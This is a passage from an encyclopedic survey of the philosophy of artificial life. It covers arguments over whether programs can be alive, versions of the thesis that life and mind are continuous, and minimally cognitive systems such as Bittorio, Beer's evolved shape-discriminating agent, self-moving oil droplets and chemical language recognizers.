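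The organism might instead be a physical process, the electrical activity in the machine. Olson replied that the corresponding process in an elephant is its metabolism, which is not the elephant, since it does not have floppy ears or weigh five tons. If the metabolism were alive as well as the animal, there would again be two elephants instead of one. This is his weakest argument, because it assumes that the animal is a material object and not a process. Someone could reject that assumption because a body keeps exchanging its molecules, and so count the animal and its metabolism as one elephant.

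Rasmussen's proposal that digital organisms inhabit a world of their own can be compared with fiction. Nobody thinks Tolkien brought a planet of hobbits into existence by writing about one. Unlike a novel, a program fixes what would happen in enormous detail, including in situations its author never considered. Olson answers that detail does not make a description true, and that a more specific description is less likely to be true. A program also runs, which a novel does not, but the running takes place in the computer, so this difference brings us back to physical things and processes.

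The remaining option is that the organism is a material object inside the machine, made of pieces of metal and silicon that the program's activity unites into a living thing, as metabolism unites the atoms of a bacterium. It would be spidery, "more vegetable than animal", and would leave a wiry corpse when the program stopped. Olson considered this the most defensible of the four options, bold but not absurd. Few champions of strong ALife had anything like it in mind. He claimed only to have shown that they had not worked out what they were claiming to create, not to have refuted them.

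### The argument from physical space

Maturana and Varela had required a living thing to be autopoietic in physical space but said little about why physical space mattered. The Australian computer scientist Dorin (1996) gave a reason in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*. An organism holds together because its parts touch, bond and push one another, and its own processes maintain this arrangement. A program's parts are connected only by rules for reading code. Moving its instructions to memory locations far apart on the chip leaves it the same program. Any unity the program has is therefore logical and does not produce a body in physical space.

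Dorin applied the argument to the "spinner" in the Game of Life, a row of three live squares that flips endlessly between horizontal and vertical. He regarded it as autopoietic within the grid, because the live squares bring about the next arrangement at each step, which keeps the cycle going. He then imagined building the grid as hardware, with a separate device for each square and wires between neighbours. The spinner would still not be autopoietic in physical space, because the manufacturer, not the spinner, determines how the switches and wires are arranged. He judged that the creatures of PolyWorld and of Thomas Ray's program Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and mutate, were not autopoietic even in their own worlds, since they do not continually produce their own parts. He proposed the name "Virtual Life" for programs that were autopoietic in their own space.

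The hardware example is a good answer to Keeley, because it shows that a lifelike pattern can run on a physical machine without the machine maintaining itself as an organism does. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Dorin says that only the machine's parts, not the program's, act causally on one another. But the state of one memory cell does help to cause the later state of another, and a defender of strong ALife will say that the program's parts are those states. Dorin also concedes that a whirlwind is autopoietic in physical space, and to avoid calling it alive he requires the self-production to be chemical. That condition rules out all robots as well as all programs, and it does so by reserving life for chemistry, which has nothing to do with physical space. And if three blinking squares count as autopoietic in their own world, the concept may be too broad to support his argument.

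### Worlds at the Santa Fe Institute

Outsiders found it hard to see how anyone could think a program was alive, or a simulated world as real as this one. Helmreich spent several months at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico, and interviewed leading American ALife researchers, including Langton and Ray. According to Hayles, who draws on his work, many of them used "world" or "universe" for any closed and consistent system in which simple low-level laws give rise to higher-level phenomena that nobody can simply derive from those laws. A cellular automaton is a world in this sense, just as the physical universe is. To someone who uses the word this way, Rasmussen's claim that R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> have equal status seems to follow from the meaning of "world".

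Some of Helmreich's informants went further and held that the physical world is fundamentally mathematical, or that it consists of information. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin had developed the second view at length, describing reality as a program that runs on a cosmic computer. If he is right, a rabbit and a digital organism are both complicated results of simple code, and the distinction between simulating a process and realizing it matters much less. The researchers' daily work encouraged the same attitude. They wrote a few rules, started the program and watched events they could not have predicted, much as a naturalist might in a forest.

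Hayles adds that the field's language and pictures helped to persuade people. The Institute's promotional video shows the programs in Tierra as jointed, ant-like bodies in a landscape inside the computer, but the actual output is a set of bar graphs showing how many programs there are of each length. Claiming that the programs were alive also had a professional advantage. A simulation's result may be an artefact of how someone wrote the simulation, and biologists can ask what it has to do with nature. If the programs are alive, they are worth studying for their own sake.

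This helps explain why the researchers felt so little need to argue for the step from simulation to realization, on which their whole case depended. It doesn't prove them wrong, since people can come to a true belief through habit or ambition. The culture was also not uniform. When an interviewer asked one Santa Fe researcher about the claim that the programs were alive, the researcher answered, "It's not the system, it's the observer", which is close to what Maturana might have replied.

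## The claim that life and mind are continuous (1991–2011)

In December 1991, Varela and the French researcher Paul Bourgine held the first European Conference on Artificial Life (ECAL) in Paris. The American conferences had mostly been about whether software could share the form of living things, but Varela and Bourgine built their programme around autonomy. They called an organism autonomous because its own processes keep it in existence as a distinct thing, and because it determines what in its surroundings matters to it. Researchers who take this view ask how a bacterium comes to have a boundary and why sugar is food for it.

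In *Patterns of Life*, which grew out of his keynote at the second European conference in 1993, Varela called Langton a typical functionalist, meaning someone who sees progress whenever a lifelike property reappears in an artificial system. Varela predicted that all such approaches would fail, because nobody can understand a level of life without finding the mechanism that makes each living unit a unit. He thought simulations could help with this but could not reconstitute life. He expected more from chemistry, where Pier Luigi Luisi's group had recently made micelles, tiny droplets in which a reaction produces the soap-like molecules that form the droplet's boundary.

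The roboticist Inman Harvey, who attended the Paris meeting, recalls in *Neurath’s boat and the Sally-Anne test* that the early American conferences tended to carry over the assumptions of physicists and computer scientists. If intelligence was a form of computation, as classical artificial intelligence supposed, perhaps life was too. In Paris he found more biologists and more open discussion of philosophy, with a flavour that "owed much to Varela". Harvey was writing decades later and as a partisan, since he describes himself as a veteran of the long dispute over whether brains work with internal representations. The American meetings were also less uniform than he suggests, since Pattee had raised his doubts in the proceedings of the first one. But the Paris programme supports what he says about biology, as it included papers on how animals learn and on computing in tissues such as the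 liver.

One of the speakers was John Stewart, whose paper was titled "Life = Cognition". Life–mind continuity, the idea that mind grows out of life and shares its principles, became central to European ALife, though its supporters did not all mean the same thing by it.

### Four versions of the claim

Stewart's equation of life with cognition revives Maturana's view that living is a process of cognition. It implies that everything alive is cognitive, including a yeast cell, and that everything cognitive is alive. Stewart (1995), in *Cognition = life*, drew out its implications for higher-level cognition, though he later loosened the equation in work with Bourgine. The equals sign also suggests that living and cognizing are one process, but this does not follow from the fact that the same things do both. Similarly, even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, the two organs are different.

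In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced two other versions into the ALife literature, in a paper on Herbert Spencer and John Dewey. Spencer, a Victorian philosopher, had described life as the continuous adjustment of an organism's internal relations to external ones, and intelligence as a more elaborate case of the same adjustment. Dewey, an American pragmatist, had traced inquiry back to the way an organism restores its balance with its surroundings when something upsets it. Oest (2024), in *Life-mind continuity*, quotes the definitions that Godfrey-Smith drew from this tradition:

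- Weak continuity holds that anything with a mind is alive, although not everything alive has a mind.
- Strong continuity holds that life and mind share an abstract pattern of organization, and that the functional properties characteristic of mind are "an enriched version" of those fundamental to life.

Godfrey-Smith distinguished both definitions from the methodological advice that, to understand a mind, one should study its role in a whole living system. A researcher can follow this advice without accepting either definition.

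Strong continuity does not include weak continuity, despite the names. A robot might find its own charging points, keep its motors from overheating and learn from its mistakes, although all its parts come from a factory. An engineer who accepts strong continuity but rejects weak continuity might believe that living things are organized to keep themselves within safe limits, and that thinking is a more elaborate version of this. She could then say that the robot has a simple mind, because it has the right organization, but is not alive, because it has no metabolism. Her colleague might accept only weak continuity, believing that reasoning has nothing in common with metabolism but that, for whatever reason, only living brains can do it. He would deny that the robot has a mind. If they accepted Stewart's equation, both would have to deny cognition to the robot and grant it to yeast.

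Godfrey-Smith originally reasoned that if the pattern of mind includes the pattern of life, anything that thinks must have "a lot of what it takes to be alive". Oest objects that something can have a lot of what it takes without having all of it, as the engineer's robot does. Godfrey-Smith later explained that he had meant a form of strong continuity that does imply the weak form.

Strong continuity excludes some theories of mind. Stillwaggon (2005), in *Toward Genuine Continuity of Life and Mind*, discusses Godfrey-Smith's observation that strong continuity conflicts with any view on which thought requires language, since most living things have nothing like language for evolution to enrich. She suggests that such a view might still be made consistent with strong continuity, but prefers theories on which thought does not depend on language. She also complains that the thesis had received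 less attention since 1994 than it deserved.

Evan Thompson, a philosopher whom Varela had long mentored, gave the claim its fullest treatment in *Mind in Life* (2007). He defends enactivism, the view that cognition is an organism's activity of making sense of its world rather than the processing of inner representations. Thompson accepted strong continuity but thought it left out lived experience. His "deep continuity" adds that some of the concepts people need to understand their own experience also apply to life.

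One of these concepts is "needful freedom", which Thompson took from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, explains it through metabolism. An organism is free of any particular matter because it keeps its form while its molecules are replaced. But it must always take in more matter, so it is also needy and has to keep reaching beyond its present state. Thompson saw this as a simple counterpart of how people face every situation as a set of possibilities for what they might do or become.

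| Version | Is a yeast cell cognitive? | Could something lifeless be cognitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart's equation | Yes | No |
| Weak continuity | Not necessarily | No |
| Strong continuity | Not necessarily | Possibly |
| Thompson's deep continuity | Yes, in a minimal way | Thompson was unsure |

### From metabolism to a point of view

Deep continuity needs a reason to think that anything matters to a cell. Jonas had offered one in the 1960s, and Varela came round to it late in life. In *Patterns of Life* he described a cell as acting "so that" it might keep its identity, and immediately denied that this implied any purpose. In a paper with Andreas Weber, which appeared in 2002 after his death, he accepted that organisms do have purposes of their own, and he and Weber used autopoiesis, the cell's continual production of its own parts and boundary, to explain how. The argument that came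 out of this runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself. A stone does not have to do anything to remain a stone, but a yeast cell that stops working falls apart.
2. The rebuilding can fail, so some conditions help the cell to continue and others threaten it.
3. The cell's own organization determines which conditions do which. An artefact such as a car gets its purpose from the people who design and use it, whereas the parts of a cell produce and sustain one another.
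4. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself. It has concerns, and the most basic of them is to go on existing.
5. Something with concerns meets its surroundings from a point of view. To the cell, sugar is food. Enactivists call this activity sense-making, and Thompson counted it as the simplest form of cognition.

Varela illustrated the last two steps with a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sucrose. A physicist can describe how sucrose affects the cell's membrane, how thick the liquid is and how the bacterium's tail beats without mentioning anything that makes sucrose food. Sucrose is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to keep going. Varela therefore distinguished an organism's environment, which an observer can describe without mentioning the organism, from its world, which is what the environment means to it.

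Varela thought that brains repeat the pattern at a higher level. What a moving animal senses depends largely on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. The nervous system closes this loop and so produces a second kind of unit, a body that acts as one thing in space. That unit has its own world, which is why fish, birds, mammals and insects perceive different ranges of colour in the same light. If he was right, this is a case of strong continuity, because a circular process gives rise first to a cell and its food and later to an animal and what it perceives.

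Critics mostly accept the first three steps, or something close to them, and reject the fourth. It is not obvious how to get from the causal fact that some conditions keep a cell going to the different sort of claim that those conditions matter to the cell. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) quotes Jonas as writing that "we impute concern" to something which exists by constantly regenerating itself. Observers do the imputing, and they could be right about the cell, but they also impute concern to cars and computers.

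Harvey compares the step with David Hume's problem of how a statement about what ought to be can follow from statements about what is. He thinks the step can be justified, but his justification also applies to cyclones. A cyclone is a distinct, self-maintaining pattern that draws energy from its surroundings, and some changes in those surroundings will end it, so an observer can speak of what threatens it. If "concern" means only that a thing keeps itself going and can stop, then cyclones have concerns, and the argument does not distinguish them from living things. Jonas's supporters could mean something more by "concern", but the first three steps do not support that stronger meaning. They can answer that a cell builds the parts it consists of and a cyclone does not. This difference is real, but it takes another argument to show that it separates things that care about persisting from things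 that merely persist.

The fifth step has a separate gap. Survival alone only separates events a cell withstands from events that kill it, but a bacterium moving towards more sugar is responding to better and worse conditions. Later enactivists filled this gap by adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and counteract the drift.

Godfrey-Smith eventually accepted part of the conclusion. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he credits bacteria with "proto-cognitive" abilities and a minimal point of view, because they sense events and respond in ways that keep them alive. Even *Mycoplasma*, among the simplest organisms known, adjusts the activity of its genes to its circumstances. But he doubts that this is enough for bacteria to have subjective experience. He also leaves open whether proto-cognition is part of having a metabolism or just so useful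 that evolution soon adds it. Perhaps an organism could have lived without it in a gentle enough environment, before smarter competitors evolved. If so, Stewart's equation would be false even if every cell alive today is cognitive.

Margaret Boden complained more broadly in 2009 that people often assume life is necessary for mind, but very few philosophers have argued for it. Even those who insist on the link, she wrote, have stated it without justifying it. She meant mainly Continental thinkers, some of whom had a following in ALife. This is harsh on Jonas, who did give an argument. But Boden wanted a reason to believe that anything with a mind must be alive, while the five steps start from a living thing and conclude that it has a point of view. Even if they succeed, they do not show that only living things can have a point of view. Jonas believed that too, but it needs the further premise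 that nothing can matter to a thing that does not have to keep making itself.

Boden considered whether evolution might supply the missing reason. Some philosophers hold that a state of an organism can be about something, as a belief is, only because of what natural selection shaped it to do. On that view, life might at least make mind possible. She replied that the self-organization essential to life may not have to include evolution, and that even if it does, someone would still have to show that mind requires evolution.

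### Wheeler's examination of deep continuity

The philosopher Michael Wheeler tested Thompson's position by asking how its main terms fit together. For Thompson, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another, form a distinct unit and determine how that unit can interact with its surroundings. A cell, a nervous system and an ant colony are all autonomous. Only the cell is also autopoietic, because it makes a physical boundary chemically. Cognition is autonomy plus adaptivity, and life is autopoiesis plus cognition.

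Wheeler pointed out that treating life as cognition with something added oddly makes life an enriched form of cognition. Readers who hear that mind is an enriched version of life expect the opposite, that all living things share certain non-mental properties and that a more elaborate version of those properties amounts to a mind in some animals. Thompson could not accept this reading, because he held that every living thing is already cognitive. Some passages in his book also suggest that nothing can be autonomous without being autopoietic. In that case life and cognition have the same requirements, and deep continuity is Stewart's equation plus an account of experience.

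Wheeler also questioned what the chemistry contributes. If an ant colony can be autonomous without making its own membrane, then autonomy already provides a self-maintaining unit that can succeed or fail, and adaptivity explains how things can go better or worse for it. He could not see what was left for autopoiesis to explain. His more general worry was that calling a bacterium cognitive in any substantial sense comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere in nature, and hides the problem of how minds arose instead of solving it. If the word is meant only in a weak sense, it is hard to see what deep continuity adds to strong continuity.

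Thompson replied that ant colonies and nervous systems consist of living cells, so they depend on autopoiesis even though they are not autopoietic themselves. He admitted that he did not know whether anything could be autonomous without autopoietic parts. With that reservation he accepted the equation of life and mind, but he would now say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of it. A single-celled organism would then make sense of its world without having the fuller kind of cognition found in things that perceive objects.

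The new wording brings Thompson much closer to the reading that Wheeler preferred, although Thompson presented it as a clarification rather than a change of view. It doesn't help with the fourth step of the argument from Jonas, because sense-making still requires that things matter to the cell.

### Bedau's puzzle and Harvey's answer

Bedau (1998), in *Four Puzzles about Life*, treated the connection between life and mind as an open question for ALife. He noted that sensitivity to the environment and some form of communication occur throughout the living world, and that these abilities are more sophisticated in more sophisticated forms of life. But this does not show a deep connection. If the mind is one adaptation among many, like wings, evolution links it to life only as it links any other trait.

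Bedau suggested that life and mind are both cases of "supple adaptation", an open-ended ability to produce new kinds of response to new kinds of challenge. Evolution has this ability, and so does a person who copes sensibly with a situation that no rule covers, but a thermostat doesn't, because it always responds in the same way to the same kind of change. He considered this explanation promising but not final, and acknowledged that no ALife model had yet unambiguously shown the continually growing adaptation found in nature.

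This version of strong continuity does not depend on metabolism or on Jonas. Its weakness is that Bedau attributes life primarily to evolving populations, whereas minds belong to individuals. A clam can be alive in Bedau's sense because it belongs to a population that adapts in endlessly new ways, even if the clam itself does much the same thing all its life and has none of the suppleness he associates with mind. Life and mind could still share a process of adaptation, but that would not ensure that they occur together in the same creature.

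Harvey gave Stewart a more deflationary answer, that life and cognition are "definitely not" equal but do loosely entail each other. They cannot be equal because they are different sorts of thing. "Cognition" covers the relations between an organism and whatever concerns it in its world, so equating these with the organism's life would be like equating a person with her friendships. But we can speak of such relations only if there is an organism, or something that can stand in for one. A wink is behaviour because a whole individual does it to convey a meaning to someone else, whereas a blink may be only a twitch.

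Harvey counts robots among the things that can stand in for an organism, writing that "as-if alive robots lend themselves to as-if cognitive descriptions". This fits the way roboticists talk and avoids the question of whether a cell has feelings, but it leaves the substitute for an organism almost undefined. Harvey accepts cyclones as "proto-organisms", though dull ones because they carry so little history, and he allows some cognitive talk about robots whose control systems engineers have designed by hand. His answer explains why people use some of the same words for life and mind, but it gives researchers little help in deciding when they can drop the "as if".

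### Continuity and strong ALife

Strong ALife, the claim that some computer processes would be alive, is about what life can consist of, while the continuity claim is about how life and mind are related. The two can conflict only when a version of the continuity claim includes a theory of life under which computer processes cannot be alive.

Weak continuity holds that whatever has a mind is alive, so a program can have a mind only if a program can be alive. Someone who accepts weak continuity and rejects strong ALife must deny that any program could think, however well it performs. Someone who accepts both can hope for minds in software, but only in software that is alive.

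Strong continuity is the easiest version to combine with strong ALife, because it is defined by patterns and functions rather than materials. Bedau held both views. He argued that whether something is a case of supple adaptation depends on how its components interact, and concluded that a computer simulation of life "could in principle create a real, literally living entity". But strong continuity does not require strong ALife. The engineer with the robot could believe that mind shares life's pattern and still hold that life requires a metabolism.

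Wheeler preferred a form of continuity based on information and representation, concepts that Varela wanted to keep out of biology. His example was the idea that genes code for an organism's traits. The sex of a Mississippi alligator depends on nest temperature, so its DNA alone does not determine it. He argued that genes can still count as coding for traits, because a code can help produce a result without fully specifying it. If codes of this kind are basic to both organisms and minds, continuity would suit computational theories better than it suits enactivism.

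Stewart's equation is logically consistent with strong ALife, but few people would welcome the combination. If the programs in Ray's Tierra were alive, they would also be cognitive, although they only copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Stewart worked within the theory of autopoiesis, in which Maturana and Varela avoided this result by requiring living things to exist in physical space.

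Deep continuity is the version of the claim that conflicts with the idea that software can be alive, because Jonas's argument starts from an organism that must work to avoid falling apart. A computer stores the state of a simulated cell whether or not the cell maintains itself, and it keeps running if the cell disintegrates. A defender of strong ALife could reply that the cell in the 1974 model must repair its membrane, since its links keep decaying, and that it is in danger within its own world. Continuity does not settle whether that danger is real or only depicted, which is the same question raised in the earlier dispute about simulation.

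Thompson argued that an autonomous system must keep itself in existence under real thermodynamic pressure, start and regulate its own interactions, and generate the norms for them. Its chemistry could be quite unlike that of cells on Earth and need not be based on carbon. In 2011 he thought that no existing robot met these conditions, including the insect-like "Creatures" built by Rodney Brooks, whose work Varela had admired. He could conceive of someone building a robot that met them without living parts, but could not see how it would make and maintain its own sensors and motors without something like a metabolism.

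## Cognitive behaviour in systems that are not alive (1988–2019)

By 2011, when Thompson doubted that any existing robot was autonomous in his sense, ALife researchers had spent two decades making programs, robots and chemical systems that discriminate, choose and steer. Hardly anyone took these systems to be alive. If what they do is cognitive, then cognition does not need life, and both Stewart's equation and weak continuity are false. Several also work without any obvious calculation, which makes them a problem for computational theories of mind too.

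### Bittorio

One of the earliest examples came from Varela, who might have been expected to resist the idea. In *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation* (1988), he wanted to show immunologists how a signal could come to mean something to a cell. A computer's designer decides what a sequence of keystrokes means, but nobody does this for a cell. Varela thought the meaning comes from the cell's own organization and history of encounters. His readers found this mysterious, so he built the simplest example he could and called it Bittorio.

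Bittorio is a cellular automaton bent into a ring, with 80 cells in Varela's runs. Each cell is at 0 or 1, and a rule determines its next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Since a ring has no ends, its processes affect only one another, which is what Varela meant by operational closure. If nothing disturbs the ring, its cells eventually all become the same, form fixed stripes, repeat a cycle, or keep changing with no visible regularity, depending on the rule.

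Varela then placed the ring in a soup of random 0s and 1s. When a digit from the soup hits a cell, the cell takes on that digit, and the ring continues to follow its own rule. A uniform ring soon becomes uniform again, and in a chaotic ring the hit makes no visible difference. Only rings with stripes or cycles can change from one lasting pattern to another.

His main example has the rule 10010000. He does not state the order of the digits, but the behaviour he describes fits a reading on which a cell at 0 turns to 1 if its neighbours match each other, and a cell at 1 always turns to 0. Eight cells are enough to show the effect, with cell 8 next to cell 1:

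| Step | Cells 1 to 8 | Hit from the soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 | None |
| 1 | 01111100 | None |
| 2 | 00000001 | A 1 hits cell 4, giving 00010001 |
| 3 | 01000100 | None |
| 4 | 00010001 | A 0 hits cell 4, giving 00000001 |
| 5 | 01111100 | None |

The first hit moves the ring into a new cycle, where it stays until a second hit moves it back. The ring's pattern therefore differs from the original only after an odd number of hits, and Varela called the ring an "odd sequence recognizer". Another ring, with the rule 01101110, changes only when two hits in a row reach the same cell.

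Varela had not programmed either ring to detect these sequences. The distinctions followed from the rule he chose and the ring's form of contact with the soup. Varela, Thompson and Rosch concluded in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that Bittorio picks out a "domain of significance" from random surroundings and so performs a minimal kind of interpretation. But they used "interpretation" for any drawing of distinctions against a background, and they denied that such simple closure and contact are enough for a system to experience a world. They offered Bittorio as an illustration of how significance arises, and expected far richer kinds in cells, brains and immune systems.

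The denial is sensible, though it leaves open what one would have to add to get experience. Even "recognizer" overstates what the ring does, because the result depends on the timing of the hits as well as their number. If the second hit comes one step earlier in the eight-cell ring, turning cell 4 from 0 to 1, the ring settles into its original cycle shifted by four cells. A more serious limitation is that no sequence of hits can harm Bittorio, because the ring holds together whatever pattern it is in. *Bittorio revisited* (2019) moved the analysis to a glider, a travelling pattern in the Game of Life, and Beer (2024) derived the limits within which a glider survives.

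### Evolved agents that tell shapes apart

In 1996 Randall Beer described a simulated agent with a body that slides left and right along the floor while an object falls towards it, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. He was interested in "minimally cognitive behaviour", meaning the simplest behaviour that raises questions of interest to cognitive science, such as how an animal tells one object from another. Beer asked whether such an agent would contain a circle detector, or any inner representation at all. Fitzpatrick took up the question in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for a course at MIT, by evolving his own agent to Beer's specifications and experimenting on it.

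The agent looks upwards along seven rays, the outermost at 30° from the vertical, and each ray registers the distance to whatever it meets. Seven sensor neurons feed five intermediate neurons, which are all connected to one another and feed two motor neurons. The difference in activity between the two motor neurons moves the agent left or right. Each neuron obeys the equation

τ<sub>i</sub> d*y<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*y<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>ji</sub>* σ(*g<sub>j</sub>*(*y<sub>j</sub>* + θ<sub>j</sub>)) + *I<sub>i</sub>*

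Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's activation, τ<sub>i</sub> sets how slowly it changes, *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, and *I<sub>i</sub>* is the input from a sensor, if there is one. The gain *g<sub>j</sub>* and the bias θ<sub>j</sub> adjust the activation of neuron *j*, and the function σ then maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. A neuron's activation decays towards zero unless other neurons or a sensor drive it. Because the intermediate neurons feed back into one another, their response depends on their past activity as well as on what the agent senses now.

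A genetic algorithm found the numbers, using a population of 100 candidates and mutation without recombination. After several thousand generations, it produced a fully competent agent. This agent first approaches every object, whatever its shape, and then either stays underneath or moves away.

Fitzpatrick switched the object's shape partway through its fall and found that the agent responded to the new shape only if the switch came early enough. He also varied the objects' size. The circles were originally 30 units across, and the diamonds, with sides of 30, were about 42.4 from corner to corner. When he enlarged a circle to 42.4 units across, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to 30 from corner to corner, the agent caught it. The agent caught objects about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided all others, including very small circles, whereas Beer had guessed that such an agent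 would distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones.

To find out how the agent measured width, Fitzpatrick gave one sensor the input from a diamond and the others the input from a circle, or the reverse. Only two of the seven sensors mattered much, and when the object started on the agent's right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre. During the approach, a diamond was wide enough to activate both at once for a time, while a circle left a gap between their periods of activity. By artificially changing the length of this gap, he could vary the agent's behaviour from catching the object to fleeing from it.

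Fitzpatrick found no circle detector in the network. The activity of every intermediate neuron differed slightly between the two shapes, but he could not identify any one difference as the cause of the choice. When he slightly perturbed each neuron at various moments, three of the five were unaffected. The other two were also robust, except between about steps 50 and 100, when a perturbation could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. He called this a bifurcation, a point at which a small difference determines which of two courses the whole system takes. The same two neurons had no particular meaning at other times, and a different pair played this role when the object was on the left. He concluded that the agent has no representation of shape in the conventional sense.

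This shows that one simple discrimination is possible without such a representation, but not that harder ones are. When Fitzpatrick made the circles and diamonds equally wide, the best agent he could evolve was unreliable. His simulation also had no noise, and his agent may have worked differently from Beer's. Beer published a detailed analysis of an agent of this kind in 2003. The philosopher Andy Clark praised it highly and, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, read it as an attempt to show that equations of motion can help explain behaviour that seems to call for the traditional method of breaking a problem into parts.

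At the University of Sussex, Harvey, Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved controllers in the real world. In 1994 they reported on a camera that hung from a gantry and moved around a small arena, where it had to approach a triangle on the wall and ignore a rectangle. They used a genetic algorithm to select the network's connections and the patches of the camera image it received. A successful controller needed only two patches, at different heights. As the camera turned, the rectangle's vertical edge crossed both patches at about the same time, while the triangle's sloping side reached one before the other. Like Beer's agent, the robot recognized a shape by moving and using a simple cue, but it worked under real lighting and with real mechanical errors.

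### Regulation without calculation

Philosophers already had a general argument that could make sense of such agents. In 1995 van Gelder asked how an engineer might keep a steam engine at a steady speed. One solution is to measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. A device that did this would store symbols for quantities and process them in order. Watt's governor does the same job, but the angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously influence each other. The arms follow the equation

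d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

where θ is the angle of the arms, ω the engine speed, *n* a gearing constant, *g* gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* friction. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their motion. None of this divides into measuring and calculating. Van Gelder also denied that the angle represents the speed, because each is always helping to determine the other. He suggested that cognition may be regulation of this kind, and Beer's agent, which changes what it sees by moving, fits the suggestion well.

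Van Gelder presented this only as a way thinking might work, and the governor does not show that it does. His point about representation is also open to dispute, because the arms rise and fall with the engine's speed and the valve responds to them, which is much of what an engineer would mean by a signal.

The standard reply is that the governor and Beer's agent are computable even if they do not compute. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take the success of evolved agents and robots to show that "cognition is not computation, as originally purported, but it is computable". Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), add that an autonomous system needs no table of instructions because its physical structure serves the same function. They argue that any behaviour reliable enough to count as intelligent must come from regular mechanisms, which an algorithm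 can describe.

This claim does not contradict van Gelder's argument. It is also too general, because a few computable agents do not show that all cognition is computable. Some researchers have looked for exceptions, for example in analogue circuits designed by artificial evolution.

The computer models cause more trouble for van Gelder's supporters. Beer's agent existed only as a program, and Fitzpatrick had to divide continuous time into very small steps to run his. If a simulated agent only depicts discrimination, as a simulated storm depicts wind, then nothing in the experiment told circles from diamonds. If it does discriminate, then computation was enough. The same dilemma applies to Bittorio, which is only a table of rules and which Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands call a "syntactic processor". The Sussex robot avoids the dilemma only in part, because it had a real camera and real walls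 but a computer still ran its network.

### Droplets and chemical automata

Chemical systems avoid the difficulty because they do not need a computer. In 2010 Martin Hanczyc and Takashi Ikegami proposed that self-moving oil droplets could model minimal perception and cognition. The droplets are nitrobenzene containing dissolved oleic anhydride, in strongly alkaline water. At the droplet's surface, the water splits the anhydride, producing a soap that lowers the surface tension. If slightly more soap forms on one side, the uneven tension pulls liquid along the surface and makes the liquid inside the droplet circulate. The circulation carries fresh anhydride to the surface and increases the imbalance, so the droplet starts to move, leaving soapy, less alkaline water behind it.

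The droplet's movement helps sustain itself by bringing the front of the droplet into fresh water. The droplets can also travel towards more alkaline water. Hanczyc and Ikegami saw this as a simple link between sensing and moving, since the water affects how the droplet moves and the movement changes which water it meets. The droplet steers without a programmed rule or a separate sensor or motor.

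The droplet's movement looks like that of Varela's bacterium swimming towards sugar, but the bacterium gets food by swimming. The droplet's fuel is inside it from the start, so moving towards water where the reaction runs faster presumably uses up the fuel sooner. The feedback keeps the droplet moving but does not renew it.

Juan Pérez-Mercader and Marta Dueñas-Díez looked for computation in non-living chemistry rather than behaviour. In 2019 they reported reactions that recognize formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognizes it by accepting the strings that belong to it and rejecting the others. In their experiments, each symbol was a dose of some chemical. They added the doses one after another to a single vessel and read the answer from the final state of the mixture. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of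 Information Handling*, summarize the three cases, each of which corresponds to a more powerful type of machine:

| Type of language | Example | What the mixture must keep track of | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Strings with at least one *a* and one *b* | Whether each symbol has appeared | Two salts that form a solid when both are present |
| Context-free | Correctly paired brackets | How many brackets are still open | An acid and a base, which shift the pH in opposite directions |
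| Context-sensitive | Some *a*s, then as many *b*s, then as many *c*s | Three matching quantities | The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction |

In the first case the salts were potassium iodate and silver nitrate, and a precipitate of silver iodate meant that the mixture accepted the string. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, the mixture oscillates between two chemical states. Doses of sodium bromate, malonic acid and sodium hydroxide stood for *a*, *b* and *c*. Each changed the frequency and strength of the oscillations differently, so the final oscillations depended on the whole string.

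López-Díaz and colleagues take these results as evidence that memory and recognition can arise in ordinary chemistry, and so may have arisen before life did. This is plausible for memory, because an oscillating mixture carries traces of earlier doses. Recognition is more doubtful. The chemists decided that silver nitrate means *b* and that a precipitate means yes, just as a programmer decides what a keystroke means. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues take the claim that a chemical reaction computes to mean that people can describe it in computational terms. The experiments show that lifeless matter can serve as a computer for someone who knows what its inputs and outputs stand for. The droplet's behaviour doesn't depend on any such interpretation, but no one has specified a computation that it performs.

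### Whether anything is at stake

These systems support a simple argument that cognition does not require life. Biologists readily credit an insect with perception when it approaches one shape and avoids another. Beer's agent and the Sussex robot do the same, and Fitzpatrick could explain in some detail how his agent did it. Anyone who calls the insect cognitive but not the robot must point to a relevant difference between them, and the fact that the robot was built is not enough.

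Enactivists who follow Jonas do see a difference, because an organism's survival is at stake and nothing is at stake for the robot. Beer's agent does not benefit from catching a circle or suffer from missing one. Catching circles counts as success only because Beer wrote a selection program that rewards it, so the standard is Beer's, not the agent's. Bittorio cannot be harmed at all. On this view, such systems behave as if they were cognitive, much as a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be warm.

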